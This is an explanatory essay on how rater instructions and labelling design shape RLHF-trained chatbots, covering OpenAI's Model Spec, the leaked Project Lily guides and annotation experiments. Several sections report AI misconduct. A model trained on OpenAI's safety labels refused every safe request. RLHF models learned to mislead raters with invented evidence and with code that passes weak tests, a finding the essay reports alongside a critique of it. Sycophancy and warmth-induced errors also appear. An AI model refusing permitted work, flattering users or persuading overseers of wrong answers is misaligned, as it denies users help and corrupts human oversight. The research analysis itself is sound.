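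OpenAI says that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions but aims to make the most important decisions understandable "in a way that is fully consistent with our intended model behavior". Consistency is a weak requirement when the public text is general. For example, the Spec calls for warmth that suits the context. One project guide could require raters to penalise any joke in a conversation about debt, and another could require them to reward a gentle one. Both guides would be consistent with the Spec, but training on the resulting labels would produce different models. The guide would then determine how the model handles such jokes, without contradicting the Spec.

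OpenAI says one reason its models depart from the Spec is that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It says it treats this as a "serious bug" and fixes it by adjusting either the model's behaviour or the Spec. If a rater guide has taught a model something the Spec discourages, and OpenAI likes the result, it can therefore revise the Spec to match. The public document would then be accurate, but training would have determined its content.

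OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that try to cover as many of the Spec's claims as possible with a few examples each. It reports that newer models comply better than older ones, though this is partly because it measured the older models against newer policies. The tests are useful for comparing a model with the Spec, but they can't show whether compliance came from raters, AI feedback or something else. A model could pass them even if some of its rater guides contradicted the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study by other researchers of whether models follow their developers' specifications, reports "significant gaps" and cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example.

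The Spec includes some promises about training as well as behaviour. One is that OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. A rater guide that named user retention as an aim, as the one for Meta's Project Omni did, would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Outsiders would need to see the guide to detect such a breach, because a friendly closing question from ChatGPT looks the same whether the company wanted to help the user or keep the user talking.

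### Project Lily

In September 2026 some of OpenAI's guides leaked. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations and criticising the model's answers. Cox had seen instruction guides, users' prompts, the rating system and Slack channels. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the conversations for personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some of it.

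The reviewer first reads the user's prompt and briefly summarizes what the user seems to want. According to Miranda (2026) in *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas*, the reviewer then evaluates four answers to it. For each answer, the reviewer marks at least three passages, explains what is good or bad about them, and gives a score from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

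This produces much more information than a single preference label. Four scores yield up to six comparisons between pairs of answers, and the reviewer has also marked at least twelve passages and given reasons. A marked passage can show which sentence was flattering. But the extra detail would affect the model only if OpenAI used the marks in training or had staff act on them.

The sources do not make clear whether OpenAI uses Lily's scores to train ChatGPT or to evaluate it. Cox writes that contractors are training the chatbot to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) calls the project part of OpenAI's evaluation process, but adds that OpenAI may use consumers' conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. The detailed criticism would be useful for both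 purposes.

On the subjects that reporters have described, the guidance is fairly close to what OpenAI has published:

| Subject | Guidance for Lily's reviewers | OpenAI's published position | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Answers should be "appropriately warm" | "Context-appropriate warmth" (2026) | Nearly the same words |
| Sycophancy | Reviewers check for it | Models should avoid it (2026) | Same aim |
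| Claims of human experience | "I know what that's like" is not allowed | On mental health, a model should not pretend to know what the user is going through (2024) | The guide's rule is broader |
| Emojis | Too many are a fault if they do not suit the context | Style is a default that can adapt to the user (2026) | Compatible, but the guide's examples set the limit |
| Accuracy | Answers should be accurate, but reviewers flag only obvious mistakes | Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override (2026) | The guide leaves most of the checking to others |

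The rule on self-description is the most specific. ChatGPT may write "I found some information", which describes something it has done, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like", which imply a career or a life it has not had. OpenAI's 2024 draft contained a similar rule for conversations about mental health. Lily's reviewers apparently apply it to cookery as well. This makes sense, because a false claim to be a chef is misleading even if it causes no distress.

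*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay on OpenAI's approach to emotional attachment, gives a reason for concern about such phrases. People have always treated objects as though they were alive, but a chatbot can reply, remember what somebody has told it and imitate their tone. Banning claims of shared experience removes one of the cues that encourage attachment but leaves others, including the warmth called for in the same guide.

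A strict version of this rule would conflict with another part of the Spec. Users can ask ChatGPT to play a character, and explicit requests generally override the model's default style. If a user asks for a scene with a talkative chef, "as a chef, I like to..." may be exactly right. A short public rule can leave this exception to common sense, but a guide for hundreds of people probably has to spell it out, or careful reviewers would mark down an answer that the Spec allows.

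### One score for warmth, flattery and truth

Warmth and sycophancy are harder to judge together than the table suggests. If a user plans to spend all their savings on opening a restaurant, one answer might praise their courage at length before explaining the risks, while another might explain the risks at once but rather coldly. A reviewer might mark the praise as flattery and the other answer as not warm enough, and give both a 5. A reward model trained only on these scores would learn nothing about either fault, although the marked passages would still record both.

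According to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them independently. If so, a model could become friendlier without agreeing more or getting more facts wrong. Lily's guides fit this view insofar as they name warmth and sycophancy separately. The single score from 1 to 7 fits it less well, unless OpenAI also uses the separate comments or other sources of reward.

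Experimental evidence suggests that the separation doesn't happen by itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer answers and then tested them on consequential tasks. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the trade-off was especially marked when users expressed vulnerability. This does not refute OpenAI, because a developer can reward accuracy as well as warmth, but it does mean that accuracy has to be rewarded too.

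One of the guides that Cox quotes asks for "helpful and accurate assistance", but according to Tech Times UK, Lily's reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams do. A reviewer who follows the guide may give a 6 to a warm answer that contains a subtle error about tax. This division of labour is reasonable if the other teams see similar answers and their judgments carry enough weight. If not, the model learns from Lily's ratings that the warm answer was nearly perfect. Google made a comparable choice when it told Gemini's raters to judge only what they understood.

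OpenAI also tells reviewers to escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns, and separate teams look for threats of violence or self-harm. This is sensible for the user's sake, but it probably means that Lily has fewer ratings of conversations with people in distress, where Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth does the most damage. A model that has learned an appropriate tone from ordinary requests would then have to extend it to those conversations with little direct guidance from this project.

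One person who reviews prompts told 404 Media that the rules change constantly and often conflict, Tech Times UK reports. OpenAI revises the Spec much less often. *SpecEval* lists three versions between May 2024 and April 2025. The reviewers' rules therefore cannot be a simple copy of the Spec, even if both express the same general aims.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is in the public domain, so a vendor could legally paste whole clauses into a guide. OpenAI wrote separate instructions for Lily, which suggests that the Spec was not detailed enough for raters to use alone. In terms of Coyne's distinction, reviewers who apply the ban on claiming to be a chef are extending OpenAI's judgment, and OpenAI can easily check whether they have done so. "Appropriately warm" leaves much more to reviewers, and unless the guide's examples narrow it down, the model will partly learn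 what a few hundred contractors consider warm.

Lily is nevertheless the best available evidence that rater instructions can put a published specification into practice. The same values appear in the guides and the Spec, sometimes in nearly identical words, and no one has yet reported a contradiction like the one between Meta's stated policy on minors and its Content Risk Standards. They may agree because staff wrote the guides from the Spec, or because both drew on the same internal decisions. If both drew on the same decisions, changing a clause of the Spec would not by itself change what reviewers reward.

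### What companies disclose

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Google a zero for not disclosing its raters' instructions. Two years earlier, Meta had disclosed more than Google when it published its Llama 2 guidelines.

Developers are also scored in the index on whether they name the five largest sources of data from their own products that they use to build a model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero because the company disclosed nothing, and another zero for how it notifies the users of those products. Project Lily depends on this kind of data, since its reviewers work from real conversations. A complete answer might have revealed that such conversations went into training, though not necessarily that contractors were reading them.

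According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI's policies allow a limited number of authorised staff and "trusted service providers" to see users' content for purposes such as improving the models. Miranda objects that OpenAI, unlike Google and Anthropic, has never stated explicitly that people read conversations. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the policies mention human access only in general terms, and a user who reads that a service provider may access content could easily imagine a technician fixing a server. Cox reports that some of the prompts in the dashboard asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

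## Experiments that change the instructions

Researchers can measure how much instructions change what raters do by randomly assigning raters to different instructions and giving them all the same items to label. Comparing a leaked guide with a published specification shows only where the two texts differ. Researchers can also train a model on each group's labels and compare the models, but this is harder and done less often.

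### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Some instructions tell raters to apply a given rule, while others ask for raters' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotation is close to what Coyne calls extending the designers' judgment, and a social media company needs it if it wants raters to enforce its content policy. A researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive annotation.

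To show the difference, the researchers randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and had to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the prescriptive group's question but received only a short definition of hate speech.

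Raters in the prescriptive group agreed with one another 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 73.9% in the descriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively.

The control group's result is the most relevant to published specifications. These raters had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Many principles in a published specification are about as long as that definition. Raters given only the principle would probably decide most contested cases by their own views, whereas a long guide can largely replace those views.

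The raters were assigned to their groups at random, so the gap between the groups shows that the detailed text changed the labels. As with InstructGPT's raters, however, high agreement does not prove that people understood the guidelines as intended.

### Facts and verdicts

Raters following a guide can judge whether an item breaks a rule, or they can record whether certain features are present, and the developer can then work out whether the item breaks the rule. A rubric of separate criteria uses the second method. Logically, the two methods should give the same answer.

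Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they do not. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a set of rules for an online forum, each with three forbidden features. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty people judged every item by the factual method, saying only whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person found any of the three. Another twenty read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

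The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the pictures. Telling the factual group what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome", did not remove the difference.

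Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when delivering a verdict because a wrong verdict might harm somebody, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes the world. This is plausible, but the largest differences concerned lunches and dogs, where a wrong verdict seems less likely to harm anyone. The researchers also class Röttger's prescriptive question as factual, because it asked whether a post was hate speech, not whether it broke a rule.

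If the result carries over to chatbots, two developers with identical policies could train their models differently because their labelling forms differ. For example, raters who tick boxes for "praises the user" and "leaves out a risk" might find more sycophancy than raters who judge whether an answer breaks the rule against sycophancy.

### Examples that raters copy

Guides also contain worked examples, and raters may learn more from these than the guides' writers intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. The datasets' creators had shown crowdworkers sample items and asked them to write more. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's sample items shared one simple word pattern, and 60.5% of the items in the finished dataset had the same pattern. In a dataset about how long events last, every sample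 question began with "how long", and so did most of the workers' questions.

The samples may not have caused that overlap, because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. The researchers therefore asked graduate students to write questions with and without seeing the samples. When students had seen the samples, 68% of their questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% when they had not. For another task, 32% of questions used "What is the name" with the samples, compared with 8% without. Only ten people took part, so the percentages are imprecise, but both differences are large and in the same direction.

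These people wrote items rather than judging them, so they most resemble raters who write ideal answers for supervised fine-tuning. An accidental pattern in a guide's few sample answers could therefore spread to thousands of written answers and then to the model. For instance, if every sample opened by restating the question, the model might learn to do so too, though nobody had decided that it should.

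### Models trained on the different labels

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested both against people's direct verdicts. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding errors to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, training on verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model, although not every statistical test confirmed the difference for comments. The wording of the question affected the models as well as the labels.

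A smaller change had a less clear effect. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues gave 917 raters the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, but varied the order of the questions and their layout on the screen. The share of labels that marked a tweet as hate speech ranged from 26.8% when both questions were on one screen to 33.5% when raters judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language.

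The researchers then trained BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, separately on the labels from each of the five layouts. The resulting models' predictions about hate speech differed, but less than the labels did. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 to 0.84 between the models and 0.48 to 0.60 between the sets of labels. Much of the difference between the labels was probably noise that training averaged out. The models also did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so there is little sign that each had learned something peculiar to its layout.

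All of these models sort items into categories, whereas RLHF learns a reward from people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether instructions can change that reward. An RLHF algorithm has to assume something about how people choose between two options. Researchers usually try to make that assumption more realistic, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to choose the way the algorithm assumes.

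Participants compared short routes in a simple computer game, where a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One assumption, called partial return, is that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Another, called regret, is that they prefer the route that departs less from the best possible play. The two can predict different choices when a route picks up a coin but leads away from the goal.

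In the main training experiment, groups of ten people learned to apply one of these rules, or neither, and each person then compared 50 pairs of routes. Another experiment skipped this training and changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that "reflects better decision-making". Everyone knew how the points worked, so the instructions changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what counted as success.

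| What the researchers changed | Rule they wanted people to follow | Did people follow it more closely than the control group? | Did the learned reward lead to good play more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, less often |
| Training in the same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, choices in another | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, choices in another | Regret | No | Yes |
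| Wording of the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

Different instructions led to different learned rewards, but following an instruction more closely did not always improve the result. People who had learned the partial-return rule applied it well, but the reward learned from their choices was worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what such choices can reveal. For example, adding two points to every move does not change which of two routes with the same number of moves scores higher, but it would make endless driving score higher than reaching the goal. Choices based only on points earned may be unable to rule out such a reward. The researchers nevertheless write in their conclusion that all their training improved the learned rewards.

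Instructions can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about expected outcomes. The question instead significantly shifted their choices towards the regret rule.

Each group had nine or ten people, so some of these results may be due to chance. The researchers also note that the difference between such rules largely disappears in most language-model training, where people judge a single answer rather than a sequence of moves. The study is therefore better evidence that instructions can change a learned reward than a guide to which instructions a chatbot developer should use.

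### Language models and detailed guidelines

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how labelling instructions affect a language model trained on the labels, but their rater was another AI model. It judged the same kinds of answers under six different prompts. The researchers then trained copies of a model with eight billion parameters on the resulting preferences and compared their average scores on five benchmarks, which covered skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation.

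The model scored 34.0 before this training. It reached 41.5 when the AI rater compared answers in pairs with no guidelines, 41.3 with general guidelines and 40.3 with the most detailed guidelines, which also required explanations. It did best, at 43.5, when the rater simply scored each answer separately. According to He and colleagues, simple instructions work better because detailed checklists narrow the rater's judgment.

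Röttger's experiment, in which people needed detailed guidelines to agree, measured something different, so the two results need not conflict. Raters can't know where a company draws the line on hate speech unless somebody tells them, whereas a capable AI model can already recognise a working program. Benchmarks of this kind are also weak evidence of whether a model learned to follow the guidelines. For example, a guideline to give warmer answers could change the tone of every reply without changing the model's mathematics score.

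### An instruction that OpenAI left out

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the most dramatic case involving a chatbot, which was an accident. OpenAI had collected human labels to teach a model which requests to refuse. The raters knew the company's policies and had been labelling similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they gathered four answers, scored them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer. OpenAI gave them detailed scoring guidelines and asked them to make the four answers diverse.

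The first model trained on these labels refused every safe request in OpenAI's evaluation set. It also received a perfect safety score, because a model that refuses everything never produces anything forbidden.

OpenAI had not specified how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal among the bad answers, and only about a third did. Across the data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. The reward model therefore gave a needless refusal almost the same score as a helpful answer, although no instruction had told raters to prefer refusals of safe requests. This could have happened even if every label was correct.

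These safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data. They could have such a large effect because the other 99% contained no requests for potentially unsafe content. If a project supplies nearly all the labels on one subject, its share of all the labels can therefore be a poor measure of its influence.

OpenAI fixed the data by hand, replacing one of the worse answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model still refused about 16% of safe requests. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the researchers changed one feature of the labels and the model's behaviour changed greatly. But they did not test what raters would have produced under a better instruction.

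In another OpenAI experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. These raters filled a gap in the instructions with their own assumptions. In the refusal case, the gap affected which answers were collected.

OpenAI's solution was to give its rules directly to an AI grader. It divided its policy into statements that could be true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. The grader estimated the probability that each statement was true, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary reward:

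total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number that describes the answer, such as the probability that it contains an apology, and each w is the weight that OpenAI's method gives that number. If the model refuses a safe request during training, the rule penalises that refusal immediately, even if no rater has labelled a similar one. Researchers still had to label 518 answers to check and adjust the grader's prompts.

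In human-graded tests, the model trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided needless refusals 97.0% of the time. The model trained on the corrected human labels scored 100% and 84.7%. On a combined score, the model trained with the rules reached 97.1 and the one trained on human labels reached 91.7, but a model trained with no safety labels reached 95.8 because it rarely refused anything. These scores compare two ways of putting a policy into training, so they do not show how much better the human labels would have been with more precise instructions.

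None of these experiments used a leaked production guide. Most used short instructions, simple tasks or small models, and OpenAI's experiment used a simplified policy written for research. A guide like Meta's 200-page standards might affect labels more than the short guides did because it settles more cases, or it might affect them less because nobody can remember all of it.

### When principles conflict or do not apply

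Even a long guide will not settle every case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) use the legal idea of discretion to describe the freedom this leaves raters. When a rater compares two answers, the relevant principles may all favour the same one (consensus), favour different ones (conflict), or favour neither (indifference). Under conflict or indifference, the principles alone cannot determine the label, so the rater has to decide.

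The researchers cannot remove this freedom simply by writing more principles. A new principle may cover some cases that the existing ones don't, but it can also conflict with the existing ones. Making a principle more specific may remove conflicts, but it then covers fewer cases.

To estimate how often raters have to use their discretion, Buyl and colleagues took two public sets of human safety preferences, one of them Anthropic's, and had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers against 21 principles. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In those cases, Anthropic's raters usually sided with principles such as rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism, and gave less weight to being helpful or protecting free speech, though no principle prevailed in every conflict.

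Raters also often disagreed with the principles when these were unanimous, choosing the other answer in 28.9% of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the other set. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes such choices as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles people write down can differ significantly from those they enforce. That conclusion may well be right, but these figures support it only weakly. They measure how often raters disagreed with GPT-4o's interpretation of 21 principles taken from a separate project. Anthropic's raters could not have misread those principles because they never received them, and Anthropic had largely let them decide for themselves what "harmless" meant.

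The study's results on trained models are more relevant to how labels affect behaviour. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict, then calculated the share of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from the raters. The share was 14–21% for reward models that the researchers trained on Anthropic's data. For two language models that they then trained with those reward models, it was 44% and 71%, slightly higher than before the training.

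If this is correct, the reward models learned how raters resolve conflicts, but the language models did not. However, the researchers tested the language models by asking them which of two answers was better, not by examining the answers they wrote. One language model went against unanimous principles about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may just have been bad at answering that kind of question.

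### How one example settles a case

To show how principles can conflict, Buyl and colleagues use a medical question with two possible answers, "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". A principle of being helpful favours the aspirin, and a principle of referring people to experts favours the doctor. A developer could publish both principles without saying which takes priority for a headache.

Suppose that raters who have only these principles split evenly, so the reward gap is zero and training doesn't change the model's existing behaviour. The developer then leaves both published principles unchanged but adds a worked example to the guide, in which a user has a mild headache and the aspirin answer gets the top score. If 80% of raters now choose the aspirin answer (an invented figure), the gap becomes ln 4 ≈ 1.4. With β at 1, a model that used to give each answer half the time would suggest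 aspirin 80% of the time. An example favouring the doctor would have the reverse effect.

It is less clear how broadly raters will generalize from the example. They might conclude that practical advice is better for mild symptoms, that being helpful always outranks referring people to experts, or that a good answer names a medicine. The last is plausible, because Parmar's students picked up the wording of their samples. A second example, in which a user has chest pain and the preferred answer sends them to a doctor, would rule out the second and broadest reading.

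The developer could not tell from the labels alone which lesson raters had drawn. As *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, raters do not normally record which guideline they relied on, so the connection between the guide and each label is lost. The paper proposes that they report the guideline with each label. In the headache case, the developer could then separate raters who had relied on the new example from those who had put helpfulness first all along.

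## Studies of how raters apply instructions and judge what they cannot check

A rater can understand an instruction and still be unable to carry it out. Suppose a guide tells raters to prefer the more accurate answer, and two answers disagree about whether it is safe to take two drugs together. A pharmacist can apply the instruction. A rater who knows no pharmacology and has no time to look it up must judge by something else, perhaps by which answer sounds more certain. The dataset records both raters' labels as judgments of accuracy, but a reward model trained on the second rater's labels would learn to reward a confident tone. The second rater followed something closer to "prefer the answer that looks accurate" than to the written instruction.

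Other raters could follow the instruction but don't, because they are rushed or bored or have handed the work to a chatbot.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a text's tone affects how many factual errors people notice. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each text. The researchers also checked a subset of the texts.

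| Tone of the texts | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of texts | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative texts, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more. The researchers admit that their ratings were not strictly unbiased, but bias would have to be very strong to explain an elevenfold difference.

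The crowdworkers were told to look things up, but their pay suggests they seldom did so thoroughly. They received £0.60 for each pair of texts, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to check both texts for seven kinds of error.

Crowdworkers also gave higher overall scores to texts that sounded more assertive (the correlation was 0.68). A model trained on such scores could learn to sound more assertive without becoming more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

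### Models that learned to persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training more directly. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In another task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

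| Task and source of the reward | People's error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

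After RLHF, people approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, readers did worse than chance. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since they used their full three minutes and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at writing faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people thought of.

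This result is much less secure than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut the passages very short during training. For about 86–88% of questions, the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the answer. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the answer was right.

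Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but, unlike in the original set-up, did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. The same fault was milder in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

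Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who have no time to check a long document. That is a poor defence of their claim to have studied standard RLHF, since their original paper did not mention the restriction. But the restriction makes the two experiments together quite informative about raters, because training produced persuasive answers when the judge could not see the facts and mostly correct ones when it could.

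### When most labels come from non-experts

A dataset can mix labels from raters who can check an answer with labels from raters who cannot. Suppose that experts pick the correct answer 90% of the time and non-experts 45% of the time, slightly less than chance because the wrong answer sounds more confident. If non-experts supply 70% of the labels, the correct answer wins

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 45% = 58.5%

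of comparisons. The table shows what follows for a model that initially gives each answer half the time, if the penalty for drift is weak (β = 0.1). All the percentages are invented.

| Labels from non-experts | Correct answer wins | Reward gap | Model's final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 58.5% | 0.34 | 97% |
| All | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

The gap of 0.34 in the middle row is small, but as before, a modest majority is enough if nothing else in the reward opposes it. In practice something often does, such as a separate preference for warmth or brevity, and it can easily outweigh a gap of that size.

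In the last row the sign has reversed, so training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Collecting more labels from the same people would only reinforce the error in the reward model. Majority voting, which strengthened a good instruction in the earlier example, here strengthens a shared mistake. If three non-experts judge independently and each is right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 42.5% of the time.

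The reversal happens once non-experts supply more than about 89% of the labels. A developer might therefore need only a few experts, provided they label the same kinds of questions as everyone else. If the experts label only mathematics and the non-experts only medicine, the average across the whole dataset will look fine despite the reversal in the medical labels.

### Judging only the style

A developer can object that non-experts don't need to judge accuracy. Google made roughly this argument for its no-skipping rule, saying that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. Whether the argument holds depends on how the developer uses that feedback.

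In the earlier example of a neat but wrong answer about a heart condition, pooling specialists' choices with those of raters who judged only the layout left almost no reward gap. If the developer instead trains one reward model on accuracy (a gap of 2.20) and another on style (a gap of −0.85), and gives style half the weight, the combined gap is

2.20 − 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 1.77

in favour of the correct answer. The raters and their judgments are the same in both cases. The defence can therefore succeed, but only if the developer keeps the scores apart until it has decided how much each should count. A single overall score leaves that decision to the raters.

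Hosking and colleagues also asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error and another group to score the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although most developers would presumably consider an invented fact worse than an unnecessary refusal.

Even when raters score qualities separately, their judgement of one can also affect their score for another. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. This made the text irrelevant but no less true, and the crowdworkers had instructions to judge each kind of error separately where possible. They still marked these texts as less factual, apparently because they had decided that the text was bad and then found more faults in it. Raters who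 like an answer's neat layout might similarly give it some unearned credit for accuracy.

A form that asks raters to check for particular errors first can reduce this problem. People who did this gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than people who gave only an overall score. Hosking and colleagues also suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of raters. These measures would not give non-experts the knowledge they lack, but they might stop a rater who has noticed a mistake from forgetting it when choosing the final score.

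### Labels without a settled preference

When raters judge how harmful a request is, they may have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels are therefore not real preferences. They draw on sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions on topics they had no opinion about, or gave different answers when the wording changed.

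In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as showing no real preference. All 25 involved either pleasantries, such as greetings and thanks, or questions of fact. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the cases do not show how common such inconsistency is.

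Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built to study disagreement, in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests was, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. Ghafouri and colleagues divided these people at the median of a measure of inconsistency, then repeatedly drew five raters at a time and recorded whether the majority rated each request above 50.

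The 18.6% is probably too high for what it describes. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. Together the two counts make 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine two comparisons, only one of which removes inconsistent raters. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline requests, whose verdicts are the easiest to reverse, and an ordinary dataset would presumably contain fewer of them.

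The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random groups of requests. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 5 to a question about how to support a friend who self-harms and 95 to a request for methods has judged both sensibly but will look inconsistent, while a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out "inconsistent" raters could then remove people who read each request closely and keep people who react to its topic.

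Comparing requests that differed only in wording gives better evidence. For three such pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to essentially the same request in other technical terms. However, three pairs is a very small sample, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

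Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They do not know how common such labels are in the data that developers use, or whether removing them would improve a reward model. They also note that consistency does not prove validity, because a rater can misread an instruction the same way every time.

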